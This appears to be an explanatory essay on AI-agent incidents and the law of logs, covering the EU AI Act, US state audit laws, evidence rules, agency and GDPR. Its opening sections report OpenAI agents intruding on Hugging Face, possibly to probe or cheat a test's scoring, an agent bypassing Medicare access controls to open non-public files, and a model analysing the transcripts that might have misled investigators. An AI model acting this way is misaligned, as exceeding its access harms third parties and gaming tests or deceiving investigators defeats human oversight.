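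The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms and limiting the investigation to a single week. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all the data came from the last week. More seriously, the investigators couldn't assess the safeguards, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. Only OpenAI and the advisers it hired could examine why the June run continued. The dates in the table above therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

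METR depends on good relations with AI companies, so it faces much the same pressure as an auditor who wants to keep a client. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

They also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that it was "very credulous". The investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A different developer's open-weight model, running on OpenAI's own computers, could have checked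 a sample without sending the transcripts elsewhere.

This matters most for conclusions about motive. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted secret information to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. In the same sample of 100 agents, the classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, but it also labeled 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, so their account of the motive is plausible but far from settled.

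Before this investigation began, METR had called for investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, work that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues got only the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't explain how training led to it.

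### Twelve weeks in Australia

Another OpenAI agent was researching Australian government spending on medicines when it met access restrictions on a Medicare portal. It got around them and opened files that weren't public. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this happened on 18 June, but Services Australia, the agency responsible, wasn't told until 10 September, 84 days later.

Hugging Face had detected its own intruder and published an account within days, which OpenAI could compare with its own records. In the Australian case, the two dates don't show when OpenAI discovered the access, so the delay could have been in noticing it or reporting it. The UK AI Security Institute did much better when one of its test agents misbehaved. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

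The manager's company could require the procurement service to log both when it discovers an unauthorised purchase and when it reports it. An auditor could then tell slow detection from slow reporting, provided the service recorded the time of discovery honestly.

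## Legal duties to keep records, and their weight as evidence

The manager's company can require the procurement service to log and report purchases by writing those duties into their contract. Legislation is little help here. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people by their faces, and an agent that buys chairs isn't one of them.

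### Three articles on logs

Suppose the procurement service also sells an agent that screens job applicants. Under the Act, the service would be the provider because it offers the agent under its own name, and the manager's company would be the deployer because it uses the agent. Three articles of the Act would apply.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
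| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events throughout its lifetime, but it doesn't set how long anyone must keep an entry. If an applicant complained in August about a rejection in January, both companies might already have lawfully deleted the relevant logs.

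The duty covers only logs "under its control", so the manager's company may have nothing to keep if the logs are on the service's servers. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor with an interest in selling an alternative, correctly warns that a system often outlasts the customer's subscription, which makes it risky to rely on the supplier's logs alone.

### Does the Act ask who gave the instruction?

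The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the official text, which lists the purposes a log must serve but, for most systems, not the specific events it must record. The log must cover whatever is relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list does not include the person who ordered the search.

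The Act therefore doesn't expressly require a record of where an instruction came from. The screening agent's log could contain every applicant's score without showing who told the agent to reject people without a degree.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a reasonable reading of "relevant" in Article 12, but no court has to accept it. The Commission's guidelines on applying these articles could settle the question.

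Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, and it doesn't mention hashes, signatures or append-only storage. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter how they work, but this does little to stop an operator from editing its own log.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as toys and lifts. The wording of Article 12 did not change (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

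The rules do not apply to a system that is already on the market when they take effect for it, unless its design later changes significantly. The service could therefore launch its screening agent in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

One reason for the delay was late technical standards. The draft of the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was out for a vote from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). By June it had reached the final-draft stage (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. The European standard matters legally because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act.

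VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the ISO draft would have companies log information including errors, recovery attempts, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. A user identifier could help show who gave an instruction. The draft also requires rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but the operator would normally run those controls. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on log protection. According to its contents page, that clause shares a page with several others, so it is unlikely to prescribe anything as elaborate as a witnessed Merkle tree.

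The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to order a company under its direct supervision to retain all data and documents needed to check compliance, and to fine a company that refuses. Such an order can't recover records that the company has already deleted or never kept.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. It applies to developers that build the most capable general-purpose models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must keep the audit report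 for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks. The audit would therefore cover records of instructions only if the developer promised in that framework to keep them, or if the auditor needed them to test another promise. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

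This could still matter for agents inside a laboratory, because *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) requires the framework to cover risks from the developer's own use of its models. If OpenAI's framework had promised a signed record of which person or agent assigned each task, an auditor could have checked for that record before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer that is slow to notice an incident can still meet the deadline. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the manager's company could not sue under it.

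California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, sets rules for AI auditors and their reports, not for the instruction records that an operator must keep. The state must set up a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must decline work if a financial or personal interest would impair their independence. Earlier versions of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so it does less to protect their independence. A companion law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, according to the journalist Richard Ramos.

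On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. None of its reported terms concerns records of instructions, but an external auditor would probably ask for such records.

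### Getting a log into an American court

A federal court treats a witnessed log like any other record. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires whoever offers a record to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. For a log, this can mean describing the software and showing that it produces accurate results. The standard is low, and the other side can still attack the log's reliability in front of the jury.

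Two parts of Rule 902, in force since December 2017, allow a written certificate to replace a witness at this stage:

- *Rule 902(13)* covers records generated by an electronic process. An engineer at the procurement service could certify how the log works and that it is accurate.
- *Rule 902(14)* covers data copied from a device or file. A technician could certify that the copy has the same hash as the original.

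The party offering the record must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

Neither certificate resolves the manager's main concern. The engineer works for the company that may have changed the log, and the technician's hash shows only that the copy matches the file on the service's disk when it was copied. If the service deleted the manager's correction a month earlier, the copy will match the edited file. A root that an independent witness saved on the day of the order would expose the deletion, but the company would have to authenticate the witness's record too.

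An authentic record can still be inadmissible as hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The manager's order usually isn't hearsay because it is an instruction, not a claim about a fact. Courts also generally don't treat entries that software writes automatically as hearsay, because no person made them. But if an employee of the service typed "manager approved 10 chairs", that would be a person's statement. The service would probably rely on the exception for routine business records, which doesn't apply if the opponent shows that the record is untrustworthy.

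Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers, without an expert, a machine's conclusion that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to show, as it would for a human expert, that the conclusion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would probably not cover a log entry recording that an order left at 10:14, but it might cover a score suggesting that Harbour's catalogue page caused the agent to choose the Regent, because the score is an inference.

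The federal judiciary published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 in August 2025, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The rule still needs the Supreme Court's approval and a period of review by Congress, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

### What European courts presume

EU law goes further for some records. Under the eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, certain tools create a legal presumption if they come from a "qualified" provider, one that a national supervisor has approved. The other party must then prove the presumed fact wrong.

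| Qualified tool | What the court presumes | What still needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data are intact | Who wrote the text, and whether it is true |
| Electronic ledger | The records are intact and in the correct order in time | Whether they are true, and whether anyone left something out |
| Electronic seal, a company's equivalent of a signature | The data are intact and come from that company | Whether the company was right, and who authorised the action |

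A qualified ledger must also establish the origin of its records, but the presumption doesn't cover origin. A service can apply a qualified seal to get a presumption of origin as well. A court can't reject an unqualified timestamp or ledger merely because it is unqualified, but the party relying on it gets no presumption.

Suppose the manager approved six chairs, but on Friday the service enters "manager approved 10 chairs" in a qualified ledger. The court would presume that nobody has changed the entry since and that it comes after Thursday's entries, but not that she approved ten. Vermont has its own presumptions for blockchain records and explicitly excludes the truthfulness and legal status of the contents from them.

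### Ten folding chairs

Suppose the manager signs an authorisation that uses the wording of her original order, and the agent buys ten folding chairs from Harbour for $1,500. She wanted adjustable desk chairs, and her company refuses to pay.

If every check succeeds, the manager's key signed the authorisation, nobody changed or revoked it, the agent ordered the folding chairs, and Harbour delivered exactly what its signed checkout described. The record then settles what she signed, what the agent bought, when, and at what price, but three legal disputes remain.

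American law generally treats software as a tool, not a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the purchase. The procurement service is a company, so it can be the buyer's legal agent. Its actual authority depends on what it could reasonably understand the manager to want, and folding chairs are a doubtful reading of "office chairs". But Harbour could argue apparent authority, meaning that the buyer's own conduct gave Harbour good reason to believe the service could make this purchase. A signed authorisation that says only "office chairs" helps Harbour, particularly if it sells the folding model for offices. The buyer would probably have to pay Harbour unless Harbour's description was misleading.

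It could also argue mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the platform. Most of the judges upheld the trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, they looked at what the programmer knew, because a program has no knowledge of its own. A court that followed this approach would want evidence about the people who designed and ran the purchasing agent, which the order's signatures don't provide.

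The company may be able to recover its loss from the procurement service if the service promised suitable purchases or failed to take reasonable care. The outcome depends on their contract, including any cap on liability. The service would struggle to argue that the agent alone was responsible. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot.

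US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't cover purchases made with actual or apparent authority. In a dispute with the card issuer, the signed mandate would therefore help the issuer, although it describes the wrong chairs. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment provider's record that someone used a card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. A mandate signed by the manager would be stronger evidence. Business customers can agree to weaker protection, so the company should check its card contract first.

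### Erasing data from a log that can't forget

If the office is in the EU, the records of the chair order may conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data when the company no longer needs it, but an append-only log is designed to prevent deletion or at least make it visible.

The right to erasure doesn't cover data that the service needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, so the manager couldn't erase her order during the dispute over the folding chairs. But these exceptions don't justify keeping all data indefinitely. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for deployers doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, as the European Commission's *Article 26* shows.

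The usual reply is that the log needs only hashes, so the service can erase the text it holds elsewhere without breaking the chain.

Regulators doubt that hashing personal data is always enough. A hash of the manager's e-mail address can link all her orders, and anyone with a staff list can find the address by hashing each one on the list and comparing. European data-protection authorities have long classed hashing as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation, meaning that it makes people harder to identify but not unidentifiable. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data-protection principles. It also said that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR.

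The service can prevent guessing by including a long random value in each hash, as AP2 does for supplier lists, and later deleting both the value and the text. France's regulator, CNIL, wrote in 2018 that deleting such a secret comes close to the effect of erasure, but didn't say the two were legally equivalent.

Whether a hash is personal data may also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every holder, because some holders may have no reasonable means of identifying the person. A witness that stores only one hash covering 212 records probably has no such means, but the procurement service has them as long as it keeps the order and the random value.

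Deleting the random value also destroys evidence, because without it no one can prove that an old copy of the order matches the log, including the manager if she needs to. The service should therefore keep the value until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and give the manager a copy of it with her order.

Hashing the order leaves the other fields in the log entry readable. If the log shows the manager's public key and the time of each order, anyone who knows the key is hers can see when she was working. She could use a new key for each order, and her company could later delete the register that links those keys to her, but it could then no longer use the register to prove that an old signature was hers.
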